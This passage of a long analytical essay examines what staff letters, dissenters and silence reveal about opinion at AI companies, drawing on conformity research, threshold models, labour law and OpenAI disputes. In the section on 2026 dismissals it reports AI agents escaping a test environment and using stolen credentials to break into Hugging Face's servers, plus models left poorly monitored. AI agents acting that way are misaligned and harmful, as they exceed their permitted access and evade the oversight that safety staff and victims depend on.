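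The results were different for articles about whether a bear had appeared on a school campus, which cited students who said that it had or had not. Four articles relying on one student's word raised belief by only 4 points, compared with 23 points for four students. People seem to understand that repeating one witness's account does not add another witness. Some disputes at AI companies are also about whether an event happened, such as whether Altman told the directors that he owned the OpenAI startup fund, and a reader might well ask who was there. Whether a company takes safety seriously is closer to an economic forecast, and readers are more likely to judge it by how many people are on each side.

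Later researchers have reduced the illusion but not eliminated it. *Getting to the source of the illusion of consensus* (Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes, 2022) argues from three experiments that it arises when people are unsure whether the original sources are independent. For example, four economists may all have used the same government figures, so a sceptical reader has no strong reason to prefer four of them to one. When the researchers stressed that the sources were independent, participants found them more persuasive. Open Forum's *Breaking the "illusion of consensus"* quotes Connor Desai as saying that explaining how the original sources used evidence to reach their conclusions also helps.

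Most of these studies had only about four voices in the majority. Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues went up to ten in *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* (2025). They showed 132 people mock social media posts about genetically modified crops, starting with one for and one against, followed by three batches of three more in favour. Some participants saw a different expert in each post, while others saw the same expert throughout. Confidence rose equally in both groups after the first batch. After that, it kept rising for those who saw new experts and stayed flat for the others. A second experiment, with 146 people and posts opposing the crops, gave a similar result.

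That is mildly encouraging for readers of a letter with hundreds of names, who may eventually notice that many people are repeating one story. However, each post in the experiment named its expert, and nobody attached a source to each signature on the OpenAI letter.

Readers also differ. Alister, Ransom and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitivity to Online Consensus Effects Within Individuals and Claim Types*, had 75 people judge 60 claims each, before and after reading four posts. Sometimes all four posts took the same side, and sometimes they split two against two. Almost everyone changed their judgments more when the posts agreed. Only about a third of participants responded to whether the posts shared a source, and a quarter of that third found a shared source more convincing. That is defensible, since a source may have many followers because it is good. *How Convincing Is a Crowd*, the same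 team's 2025 journal article on 78 American adults, also found that most people did not respond to whether sources were independent. It reports that agreement was more persuasive on claims that people could in principle check, which would include many allegations about what a company did.

### Separate people and organised groups

Readers could see a mass letter as several hundred separate judgements or as a single act by the staff. In 1977 the psychologist David Wilder found that the same number of people giving their opinions on videotape had more influence when viewers saw them as unconnected individuals than when they saw them as one group. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong gives the usual explanation, that once people perceive a group, its opinions no longer seem to reflect the individual members, so a fifth or sixth member adds little influence.

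Stephen Harkins and Richard Petty reported in 1987 that several speakers who each gave a different argument persuaded listeners more than one speaker who gave all of those arguments. The speakers lost this advantage if listeners believed the speakers had worked out their views together as a committee.

Based on these results, the hearts that OpenAI employees posted one by one on the Saturday night may have helped Altman more per person than the letter did. Likewise, thirteen dissenting insiders who sign a joint open letter may persuade fewer readers than thirteen who resign at different times and explain themselves separately.

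However, the finding about committees is shaky. Pfänder and colleagues tried to reproduce it with 200 people, who saw three similar estimates from players and read that the players had either answered alone or talked at length first. Participants were slightly more confident when told the players had talked, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. They may have been right, since groups that discuss a problem often get better answers. Perhaps people distrust a committee that seems to have an agenda and trust one that seems to be solving a puzzle, but the experiments do not settle this. If that explanation is right, people would trust signatories who compared notes about what the board had done more than signatories who were trying to force a result.

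### What readers do when they learn of pressure or money

Employees have since described pressure to sign and worry about the share sale. Audiences who know about such pressures take them into account, but usually still side with the majority.

Richardson and Keil (2022), in *He only changed his answer because they shouted at him*, told 40 adults and 80 children a story about five pupils who had to remember which box held an animal's favourite food. Four gave one answer and the fifth gave another, then changed his answer after the others either shouted at him or reacted with surprise and talked it over. Only 2 of the 40 adults thought he had sincerely changed his mind after the shouting, compared with 27 after the conversation. Yet 34 adults thought the majority was right after the shouting, and 39 after the conversation.

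An earlier experiment by the same two researchers shows how both reactions can make sense. Adults watched a six-to-four majority grow to nine to one. When the majority won converts by talking, participants became more confident in its answer. When the majority shouted, participants were only as confident as they had been at six to four, because they ignored the forced converts but still counted the original majority.

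A reader who heard that OpenAI employees had pressed one another to sign might reason the same way and use the first published count of 505 signatures, about two-thirds of the final staff total. The dissenters would still be heavily outnumbered, and even that count could overstate the letter's independent support, because some of the first 505 may have felt pressure too. Readers of the story can see exactly who gave way, but nobody can tell which OpenAI employees signed because of pressure.

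The rising count may itself have persuaded people. In gambling games described by Richardson and Keil, adults copied the choice that was gaining players fastest, apart from any tendency to follow the majority. The published total rose throughout 20 November, so anyone following the news saw a trend as well as a majority. Richardson et al. (2025) describe the evidence on whether people see through such bandwagons as mixed.

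Financial interest weakens the effect of agreement more reliably. Pfänder and colleagues showed 199 people sets of three experts' predictions for the price of a stock. Half the participants read that the experts had nothing to gain, and the other half read that all three had invested in the stock and would profit if others believed it was worth a particular amount. On a seven-point scale, participants rated close predictions 1.9 points more accurate than scattered ones when the experts had no stake, and 0.9 points more accurate when they did.

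A second test, with 200 people, used three financial advisers who each recommended one of three investments. When the advisers had no stake, participants rated an adviser's chance of being right about 37 points higher if both colleagues agreed than if both disagreed. When participants read one sentence saying that all three advisers had already put money into the same option, the gap shrank by only about a quarter, to about 28 points, even though the advisers now had an obvious reason to agree.

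OpenAI employees with shares to sell were in a comparable position, although they also had other reasons to sign, while the advisers had only one motive. Readers can discount the letter for the share sale only if they know about the sale. If they behave like these participants, a newspaper that mentions it will make the letter less impressive to them, but they will still find it somewhat impressive.

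### When a few dissenters persuade

The classic conformity experiments studied people inside the group, so they apply more to an employee deciding whether to sign than to an outsider reading the news. In the 1950s Solomon Asch asked people to say aloud which of several lines matched another in length. As Oktar and Lombrozo describe it, six to nine actors answered first, sometimes all giving the same obviously wrong answer, and the one real participant answered last. Most participants went along at least once, and a smaller number later said in private that they had changed their minds. People conformed less when they could answer privately.

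Overall, Asch's participants gave the group's wrong answer about a third of the time. When he planted one ally who answered correctly, they did so only about a quarter as often. An actor who picked a line even further from the truth than the majority's choice also helped participants answer correctly, so the ally helped mainly by breaking the group's unanimity. By this logic, one well-known colleague who openly refused to sign the OpenAI letter could have made refusal much easier for others, whatever the colleague's reasons, but the obvious candidates, Sutskever and Murati, both signed.

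An ally helps people who already doubt the majority. Serge Moscovici, a social psychologist, tested whether a minority could move people who had no doubts. In experiments he published with two colleagues in 1969, groups of six looked at slides that were plainly blue and called out the colour. Two of the six were actors. Their consistency mattered, though the effect was small. When both said "green" every time, the real participants said "green" in about 8% of their answers. When the actors said "green" on only two-thirds of the slides, the figure was about 1%, hardly more than among people who had heard no actors.

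Wendy Wood and colleagues later combined 97 experiments on minority influence. They found that minorities had the least effect on what people said in public about the disputed point and the most effect on their private opinions about related matters. People seem to avoid siding openly with an unpopular minority while absorbing some of its reasoning. If that holds outside the laboratory, a poll taken the week after a resignation would understate the resignation's effect. A reader might keep believing that OpenAI was well run and still become more willing to support outside testing of AI models.

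Consistency can also backfire, because an audience may take it as a sign either that the dissenters have seen something or that they are rigid and cannot let a grievance go. Simply Psychology's *Moscovici and Minority Influence in Psychology* emphasizes whether the majority can see the minority's position as reflecting something real. It adds that minorities do better when they get the majority to weigh both sides, and that open debate of their arguments helps. A bare accusation gives people less to weigh than a dated memo or a named decision would. Oktar and Lombrozo note that people tend to regard anyone who disagrees with them as ignorant, biased or unintelligent, so if a dissenter gives no reasons, the audience may assume unflattering ones.

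Audiences can dismiss a critic more easily when the critic has a visible motive. People who discount advisers with a stake in their advice presumably also discount a critic who now works for a competitor. A critic who lost money by speaking should seem more credible. Kokotajlo, for example, is hard to dismiss as self-interested because he risked his equity by refusing OpenAI's exit terms. However, none of these studies measured how much credit audiences give for such a sacrifice.

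Minorities in laboratory studies may also be a poor model for dissenters at AI companies. In *Self definition defensive processing and influence*, Wood, Pool and colleagues (1996) note that researchers often define a minority as having no special competence or status, to distinguish it from experts and leaders who hold unusual views. Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist, and Leike led research on long-term safety. Their roles give audiences a reason to listen that Moscovici's actors could not offer, but not if audiences read only that "a former employee" has criticised the company.

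### One speaker from each side

News reports often quote one critic and one defender without saying how many people hold each view. This can make an isolated view look like half of an even split, an effect that media critics call false balance. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether readers can correct for this effect if they also see those numbers.

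His participants learned how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue. According to the University of Waterloo, the issues in one experiment were economic and the experts belonged to a panel convened by the University of Chicago. Participants who also read a comment from one expert on each side were worse than those who saw only the count at telling which issues experts largely agreed on. Pacific Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance* reports that people who read the comments were about one-third less likely to believe there was a consensus. Giving readers the numbers therefore does not fully correct the impression left by one speaker from each side.

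A plain statement may work better than a table of figures. Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* describes later research in which readers gave less weight to people who deny climate change after reading a statement emphasising how widely experts agree.

The two common ways of covering a company dispute therefore give readers opposite impressions. A headline with the number of signatures makes dissenters look like a fringe, while an article that quotes one current and one former employee makes the staff look evenly divided. Either impression can be wrong. Koehler's count was a sensible benchmark because he was asking what a panel of experts thought, and he counted only panel members. A company's full staff is a much worse benchmark for a dispute about safety testing. If ten people ran the tests and five thought the company had cut them short, an article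 quoting one person from each side would reflect the testers' views more accurately than a letter with hundreds of names.

### What a mass letter does, and to whom

A mass letter probably makes dissent look unrepresentative to a general reader, and probably also makes the dissenters look mistaken. The evidence for these two effects comes from different experiments. Koehler asked people how far experts agreed, while Pfänder, Yousif, Alister and their colleagues asked who was right or what was true. Readers of a letter signed by 97% of employees have good grounds to think that few refused to sign. They have much weaker grounds to think that few share the dissenters' doubts, and weaker still to think that the doubts are unfounded.

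The effect should be largest among people who have no opinion of the company, and much smaller among those who have already made up their minds. Most of the experiments deliberately used people without an opinion, or topics on which few have strong views. Oktar and Lombrozo describe a study of 96 controversies in science, politics, morality and religion, in which participants learned how many people really disagreed with them. On average, there was about 25% more disagreement than they had assumed. Even so, about 85% said they did not question their views, and about 75% did not change them at all. Messages about scientific consensus shift beliefs by roughly 0.1 to 0.3 of a standard deviation on average, or 2 to 6 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 20. Someone who already distrusted Altman would probably have taken the letter as a sign of his hold over the staff.

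People who know which employees saw the disputed events should also be harder for a majority to sway. Children as young as four will side with one informed person against a majority if everyone in the majority knows less, according to research cited by Richardson and Keil. Adults can surely do the same, but they have to know who was informed, and a list of signatories rarely shows that. Most readers other than board members, regulators and reporters who cover the lab can't find out.

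In the experiments, the larger and smaller sides answered the same question, whereas the OpenAI signatories and the board answered different ones. None of these studies tested whether readers notice when a majority has answered a different question, or measured how much the public already trusts AI company employees, former employees or whistleblowers.

A fairly simple experiment could test how audiences weigh a majority against a few dissenters. Every participant would read the same account by a former employee of an AI company, who says that managers cut short the safety tests on a new model. One group would read nothing else. A second would also read that 95% of current staff had signed a letter that supported the chief executive but did not mention the tests. A third would read about the same letter and learn that a share sale depended on the chief executive staying and that colleagues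 had pressed one another to sign. A fourth would read a letter in which 95% of staff said the tests had been thorough, and learn that only 2% of them had worked on testing.

Participants would then estimate what share of the staff privately agreed with the former employee and how likely it was that managers had cut the tests short. They would also rate the former employee's competence and motives. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations would require almost 400 people in each group, or about 1,600 in all. If the second group doubted the allegation more than the first, readers would be treating support for an executive as evidence about the tests. If the third group doubted it as much as the second, telling the public about money and pressure would do little to reduce that doubt. The fourth group would show how much readers believe a direct denial from people who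 mostly could not have known whether the tests were cut short.

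## Public support, private belief and silence

Only the staff know whether they privately agree with a staff letter, so an outsider who treats the 97% as evidence of opinion at OpenAI has to estimate private agreement from the number of signatures. That estimate depends mostly on how many of the people who disagreed would have signed anyway.

### What counts as preference falsification

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" and set out the theory at length in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). In his account, people deciding what to say in public weigh the outcome they want and the satisfaction of speaking their minds against how others will treat them. If they expect bad enough treatment, they say something they don't believe. One of his main examples is communist Eastern Europe, where governments looked secure until 1989 partly because citizens who disliked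 them pretended to be loyal. Once those governments fell, people who had sincerely supported them had a reason to claim they had always opposed them.

People can therefore also misreport their views after the event, which is another reason to be cautious about the 2025 claim that many signatories had never really trusted Altman.

A simple test for preference falsification is whether the person would have given the same answer in a secret ballot. Suppose an engineer who thinks Altman is an honest and capable chief executive signs the letter. She would also vote for his return in secret. A colleague who wants Altman back signs too, though he would never work for Microsoft. He is exaggerating what he will do if the board refuses, as a bargaining tactic, but he is truthful about the result he wants. A researcher who thinks the board was right signs because her manager will see the list. She would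 vote against Altman in a secret ballot, so she has falsified her preference.

Employees may sincerely support Altman's return for financial reasons. An employee who distrusts Altman but wants the share sale to go through would vote for Altman's return even in secret. His signature accurately reflects what he wants, but it would be a mistake to read it as a judgement of Altman's character. If he also publicly praised Altman's integrity to please his colleagues, he would be misrepresenting his beliefs.

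Most of the reasons signatories have since given, such as saving the company or keeping its staff from moving to Microsoft, would pass the secret-ballot test. The employees who felt pressed to sign are the most likely to have falsified their preferences, though some of them may also have wanted Altman back. The first premise of the argument from numbers can therefore be false even if almost none of the signatories lied.

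### How a small change can decide the count

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter explained how almost everyone in one group can act while hardly anyone does in another, even when the two groups hold nearly the same opinions. He assumed that each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. His main example was a riot, but the reasoning applies equally well to signing a letter.

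Suppose a company has 100 employees, whose thresholds run from 0 to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 signs unprompted. That signature is enough for the person with a threshold of 1, their two signatures are enough for the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 have signed.

If the employee with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still sign, but nobody would sign second, because the next two people would both be waiting for two signatures. The letter would end with one name on it. The two companies differ only in that one of the 100 employees is very slightly more cautious at the second. Granovetter pointed out that a newspaper would probably describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as one troublemaker watched by respectable citizens. A reporter covering the two companies might likewise write about a staff revolt at one and a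 disgruntled employee at the other.

This example is unusually fragile because only one person has each threshold. But Granovetter found a similar jump with a more realistic spread, in which 100 people's thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation is about 12, around six people join, but if it is slightly above 12.2, nearly everyone does. An opinion poll would probably not detect the difference between the two groups.

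An employee's threshold for signing measures willingness to act, which is different from belief. Three employees may all wait for 300 names before signing, one because he admires Altman but is shy, another because she wants to bargain and knows that a threat from ten people would be useless, and a third because he opposes the letter and will sign only when refusing becomes conspicuous. A cascade of signatures can therefore reveal hidden agreement or hide disagreement, and the final number is the same in both cases.

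At OpenAI, the published count of signers rose from 505 to 747 in a day. A cascade could explain the rise, but so could people seeing the letter at different times and signing when they got to it. Even the first signers had some idea of what others thought, because dozens of colleagues had already posted hearts in support of Altman on the Saturday night.

Thresholds can also keep critics quiet. If 40 people at a company have the same worry and each would speak publicly only after three others had, nobody speaks. A joint letter avoids this because everyone goes public at once, provided the organisers can approach people privately beforehand. Organisers can also promise to publish the names only if a set number of people sign. This promise helps timid supporters more than it pressures opponents, since nobody can see who hasn't signed until the letter is out.

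### What a 97% signature rate could mean

A little algebra gives the share of staff who privately support a letter, if one is willing to guess how each side behaves. Here a supporter is anyone who privately wants what the signatories demand, for whatever reason, and a non-supporter is anyone who is opposed or indifferent. Let *p* be the share of staff who are supporters, *a* the share of supporters who sign and *b* the share of non-supporters who sign. The overall share of staff who sign, *S*, is the total from both groups:

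*S* = *ap* + *b*(1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives:

*p* = (*S* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

Suppose *S* is 97%, as at OpenAI, and 99% of supporters sign, with the other 1% on holiday or away from their messages. If 90% of non-supporters also sign, true support is 0.07 divided by 0.09, or about 78%. The table gives the result for other values of *b*. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured how OpenAI's non-supporters behaved.

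| Non-supporters who would sign | True support | Chance that a signer is a supporter | Chance that a non-signer is a non-supporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 100% | 67% |
| 50% | 96% | 98% | 68% |
| 90% | 78% | 79% | 74% |
| 95% | 50% | 51% | 83% |
| 96% | 33% | 34% | 89% |

Near the bottom of the table, small changes in the assumptions greatly change the estimate of true support. If 96% of non-supporters sign instead of 95%, the estimate falls from 50% to 33%. If 98% of supporters sign instead of 99%, and 95% of non-supporters still do, it rises from 50% to 67%. We therefore can't tell from the count alone whether the company is divided or contented unless we know the pressure to sign to within a point or two.

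At the top of the table, even if half of all non-supporters would sign, 96% of the staff really support the letter. Support falls below half only if more than 95% of non-supporters sign. In Asch's experiments, people gave the group's wrong answer only about a third of the time, so ordinary social pressure looks too weak to produce a rate that high. But Asch's participants had nothing to gain by conforming. An indifferent employee at OpenAI could protect a job, a team and perhaps a large payout by signing, so a rate of 80% or 90% is quite believable, though most of the staff would still have wanted Altman back at that rate.

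A refusal to sign can be more informative than a signature. If 99% of supporters and 90% of non-supporters sign, supporters are only 1.1 times as likely as non-supporters to sign, but non-supporters are ten times as likely as supporters to refuse. At a company of 770 people where 23 did not sign, those rates imply that about 17 of the 23 were non-supporters and six were supporters. A reporter would still need to ask each of them why, since some people refuse for other reasons. Aschenbrenner, for example, wanted the board to resign but refused to sign. Interviewing 23 people is realistic, and the reporter would probably learn more from them than from another hundred signatories.

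Survey researchers can use a list experiment to estimate private support where people may be afraid to answer. A random half of the respondents sees a few harmless statements and says how many apply to them, but not which ones. The other half sees the same list with a sensitive statement added, such as "I support the president". The difference between the two groups' average counts is an estimate of the share who agree with the sensitive statement.

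Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues used the list method in Russia in 2015 and estimated support for Vladimir Putin at about 80%, within ten points of what people said when asked directly (*Is Putin's Popularity Real?*, 2017). In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024), Carter, Carter and Schick found that more than 90% of their respondents in China approved of the Communist Party when asked directly, but the list method put support between 50% and 70%. Very high public approval was mostly sincere in Russia and much less so in China, and nobody could have known this from the direct answers alone. The method would be rather imprecise at a company the size of OpenAI in 2023. Even if all 770 employees took part, the margin of error would be roughly 13 points either way, so a secret ballot would work better.

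### When near-unanimity weakens the evidence

More agreement should sometimes make an observer less confident, and *Too Good to Be True* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) explains why. The paper mentions a rule of ancient Jewish law that judges could not unanimously convict someone of a capital crime, because unanimity suggested that something had gone wrong with the trial. One of its own examples is a police identity parade, in which witnesses try to pick out a culprit they saw only briefly.

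The following numbers are simpler than theirs but give the same pattern. Suppose the suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent. In a fair parade, each witness independently picks the suspect half the time if he is guilty and 15% of the time if he is innocent. There is a 1% chance that the parade is rigged, perhaps because the suspect is the only man with a beard, and then every witness picks him, guilty or not.

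After one identification, the chance that the suspect is guilty rises from 50% to 76%. It peaks at 91% after three in a row, then falls to 80% after five and 52% after ten. Ten honest witnesses who are each right half the time would all identify a guilty man less than once in 1,000 parades, so after ten identifications a rigged parade is a much better explanation. If the parade was rigged, the witnesses provide no information about his guilt.

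The pattern depends on witnesses often failing to identify a guilty suspect, and on a flaw that affects all of them at once, such as a rigged parade. If each witness had a 99% chance of picking out a guilty suspect, ten identifications would be expected and confidence would stay high. Even when both conditions hold, confidence falls only to its level before any identifications. Unanimity alone is evidence of innocence only if rigged parades are more common when the suspect is innocent.

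The model only partly fits a petition. Pressure to sign is the kind of shared failure the model describes, since it can produce almost the same list of names whatever people think. But the witnesses in the model decide separately, whereas OpenAI's staff could watch the total grow. Signing is also easier than recognising a stranger. If nearly every supporter would sign, as in the estimate above, then 97% is unsurprising in a company that really does support the letter, and extra signatures are no reason for suspicion.

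How surprising 97% was therefore depends on how many employees would have signed without pressure. Busy people ignore even causes they like, so on an ordinary workplace question it would be very odd for 97% of a company to sign anything within a day. But on the Monday after Altman's dismissal, employees thought the company might disappear that week, and a sincere shared fear can get people to sign as quickly as a threat can. The near-unanimity is good evidence that something affected almost everyone, but it doesn't show what, and by this reasoning it could never count as evidence that Altman had misled the board.

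### How American law treats what employees tell their employer

Judges and labour officials have dealt with this problem for decades, because employers often want to show that their workers are on their side. The National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that enforces the law on unions, has strict rules for employers who want to ask workers whether a union has the majority support it claims. In *Struksnes Construction Co.* (1967), the board reasoned that when an employer asks about union sympathies, workers tend to fear reprisals if they answer in the union's favour.

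Since that decision, the board has treated an employer's poll as unlawful, barring unusual circumstances, unless it meets five conditions. The poll's purpose must be to find out whether the union really has a majority. The employer must explain this purpose to the workers, assure them that there will be no reprisals, and hold a secret ballot. The employer must also not have committed unfair labour practices or otherwise created a coercive atmosphere.

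*Allegheny Ludlum* (2001) involved something closer to a public show of support. A steel company had filmed its workers for a video urging them to vote against a union. The board held that asking an individual worker to appear in such a video amounts to asking which side the worker is on. A company may announce that it wants volunteers, but it has to say what the video is for, promise that nobody will be rewarded or punished for their choice, and let people decide without a supervisor present. A federal appeals court upheld the decision the next year.

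Neither ruling applied to the OpenAI letter, in which staff addressed the board that legally controlled their employer about its chief executive. But the rules are a good guide to what makes a count of employees useful, and the letter lacked the most important safeguard, secrecy, because staff signed it openly. The likely source of pressure was also unusual. The directors had the formal power, but they would probably soon be gone, while the managers who wanted Altman back would still be deciding on promotions.

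Class actions provide a second, more mixed body of rulings. In these cases a few workers sue on behalf of many, typically over unpaid overtime or missed breaks, and the judge must decide whether the workers' situations are similar enough for one case. Employers often respond by collecting sworn declarations from current employees who say they have no complaint. Lawyers for the workers call these "happy camper" declarations.

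Employers are generally free to gather statements from potential class members. The Supreme Court held in *Gulf Oil v. Bernard* (1981) that a judge may not restrict communication with them without specific findings that a restriction is needed. But judges do look at how the employer obtained the statements. In *Longcrier v. HL-A Co.* (2008), a federal judge in Alabama threw out declarations because the company had presented the interviews to hourly workers as a survey, without telling them about the lawsuit. A California judge took a similar view in *Quezada v. Schneider Logistics* (2013), where a warehouse company had misled workers about why its lawyers wanted to talk to them.

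Other judges have accepted such declarations. In *Maddock v. KB Homes* (2007), a federal judge in California found no sign that a housebuilder had coerced or deceived its current employees, so he declined to strike their statements. He also refused to let the case go ahead as a class action. In *Dailey v. Sears, Roebuck* (2013), a California appeals court upheld a similar refusal. The trial judge had relied partly on Sears's declarations from managers at its car-repair centres, who described how much their work varied. An admissible declaration can still carry little weight. In *Creely v. HCR ManorCare* (2011), a federal judge in Ohio would not let declarations from a nursing-home company's contented employees block the first stage of a pay claim, because weighing one group of workers against another belonged to a later stage.

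One court treated near-agreement among employees as a warning sign. After a judge allowed a class action against the Chinese Daily News, a newspaper in California, most of the employees who received notice of the case opted out. The judge cancelled the opt-outs, citing their unusually high number as well as threats to people's jobs. A federal appeals court agreed in 2010. The Supreme Court later sent the case back because of a new ruling on class actions that was unrelated to the opt-outs.

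These courts asked who had approached the workers, what those people had told them and what the workers risked by refusing. They did not assume that current employees lie for their employer. Outsiders can ask the same questions about a staff letter but, unlike a judge, they cannot compel anyone to answer.

### OpenAI's dismissals in autumn 2026

Silence is harder to interpret than a signature because it isn't tied to a specific text. A dispute that began at OpenAI in October 2026 illustrates the difficulty.

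On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees who had worked on sensitive matters: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of an incident in July, when a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI let researchers from two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company. Wang helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

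On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. They wrote that the way the company had carried out and explained the dismissals had made their former colleagues "afraid to speak". They said staff had previously been free to disagree openly and had worked closely with outside experts. They argued that if behaviour that was normal a month earlier could now get someone dismissed without warning, remaining staff had to guess what was still allowed. They asked OpenAI to circulate the letter internally and ended with the slogan staff had posted in support of the company in 2023, that OpenAI is nothing without its people.

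Their accounts of the dismissals differ in detail. Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that it fired him for the way he had communicated with METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes his description of a security guard taking his badge and walking him out of the building. Balesni said the company told him that he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said the company's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and its IT staff had not removed it when she asked. She said that when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

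Korbak and colleagues also denied being the source for an article in The Information about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They pointed out that the article had damaged their efforts to get AI companies to agree on limits to such designs. They had heard of another allegation, about a shared memo at board level, but said OpenAI had never raised it with them.

OpenAI denies that it punished the three safety researchers for raising concerns. It first said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October it added that it had acted after an investigation and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It said its work required a high degree of trust but did not specify what the three had done. The company told Forlini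 there was a pattern of violations but did not link it to METR or the Hugging Face incident. It told NPR, in NPR's paraphrase, that each of them had broken its policies more than once and that the problem "went beyond" their work with an outside evaluator. That wording suggests that the work with METR was at least part of the problem.

A possible explanation emerged later that month. OpenAI reportedly dismissed the three after checking their personal phones and finding that they had used disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes this report and a letter to Altman from 20 House Democrats, who asked what the three had shared and why it justified dismissal. A company investigating a leak would naturally be suspicious of disappearing messages, but people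 who work on security use them routinely, and the three say they never gave confidential information to outsiders.

The public cannot tell from this who is right. OpenAI may hold records that would justify the dismissals, and it may have privacy or legal reasons not to publish them. The three have given specific accounts that the company could contradict in equal detail, and by early October it had not. But they too have an interest in how people see their dismissal, and they can report only what the company chose to tell them.

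### What current colleagues said

OpenAI gave NPR an internal memo from a research leader it did not name. The research leader wrote that the company "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations and added, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns". OpenAI said the research leader had shared the memo with staff on Wednesday 7 October, the day before the three posted their accounts, so it was not a response to the publicity.

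A current employee wrote the memo, so it is closer to insider testimony than a press statement is, but it is weak evidence of what colleagues thought. The author is a manager, the company chose which memo to release, and readers cannot find out whether the author had seen the evidence against the three. Agreement with the recommendations also does not settle the dispute, since a company can support outside audits and still dismiss someone for talking to auditors improperly.

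Forlini described continuing controversy among the staff, but ABC News quoted no current employee. Wang had publicly urged colleagues to take a stand, warning that otherwise they might be next. A quiet response would be weak evidence for either side, though someone who already believed OpenAI could take it as a sign that people who knew the three thought the company had been fair, and someone who believed the three could take it as proof that they were right about the fear.

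### Why silence is neither assent nor dissent

Employees have many reasons to say nothing about a dismissal, whatever they think of it. Most will not know what the investigation found. Some may be friends of the dismissed person and worry about making things worse, while others may approve of the decision but not want to seem to be currying favour. Confidentiality terms discourage both groups from speaking.

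Workers often keep quiet even when nobody has just lost a job. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees from several industries, and 34 recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a superior. The most common reason was fear of being seen as a troublemaker or complainer. If so many people hesitate to raise concerns with their own boss, very few are likely to criticise the company in public.

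A dismissal can further reduce the number of employees who object publicly without changing anyone's opinion. As an invented example, suppose 100 people work on safety at a company, and one in ten of those who object to a decision normally says so publicly. After the company dismisses three of their colleagues and has a guard escort them out, the rate falls to one in 50. An outsider should expect to hear from one critic whether ten people object in normal times or 50 object after the dismissals. As with the signatures, the outsider cannot infer how many people object from how many speak without knowing how willing people were to speak.

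One person's silence is even less informative. In the same example, 98% of those who object to the dismissals stay silent. If 5% of those who approve would defend the company publicly, the other 95% stay silent too. The likelihood ratio is 98 to 95, or about 1.03, so the silence gives a listener almost no reason to change their estimate of whether that person objects.

The dismissals could cause this fear even if they were justified. If OpenAI had good reasons but kept them private, a cautious researcher would get much the same impression as if it had none. Employees who believe the report about personal phones would also be more careful in private conversations, so outsiders who ask friends at the company about the mood there would get less reliable answers.

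The three were in a good position to know that their colleagues were afraid, since they had worked with them until the previous week. But they did not say how many people had told them so, and colleagues who thought the dismissals were fair would have been less likely to get in touch. Similar claims about OpenAI predate this dispute. Fortune (2024) reported that Kokotajlo, the former researcher who had refused the company's exit terms, described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about the risks of AGI, meaning AI that can do most things as well as people. He also said that the communications and lobbying teams had a growing say in what researchers could publish. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reports that the company had dismissed the researchers Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov earlier that year. An employee who remembered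 those cases might have been cautious long before October 2026.

Yet three months earlier, in July 2026, 394 people at OpenAI had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, according to Korbak and colleagues. In that open letter, AI company staff called for a way to slow the development of the most advanced systems. OpenAI's employees had probably not stopped caring about safety by October, so fear is a more plausible explanation for their silence. But the comparison is imperfect, because signing a letter about the whole industry with more than a thousand other people is much safer than accusing one's own employer over a personnel decision without knowing the facts.

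Employees who are silent in public may also have objected internally. In their letter to Altman, the House Democrats cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to Constantin, executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly for the models to ship on time. An outsider would have heard nothing from either employee during those months and could easily have assumed that both were content, like most of their colleagues.

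## How much each further voice adds

The argument from numbers also assumes that each further voice adds information. Even if every signature on a staff letter is sincere, 747 signatures may be only slightly better evidence than 50. A secret ballot would have shown what OpenAI's employees privately believed, but not whether they had reached those beliefs independently.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

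The mathematical case for trusting majorities goes back to the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* sets out the modern version. A group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct. Each member has the same chance, above 50%, of being right, and whether one member is right has no bearing on whether another is. The chance that the majority is right then rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty.

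Suppose each person is right 60% of the time. With three people, the majority is right about 65% of the time. With 11 people it is right 75% of the time, and with 101 people, 98% of the time.

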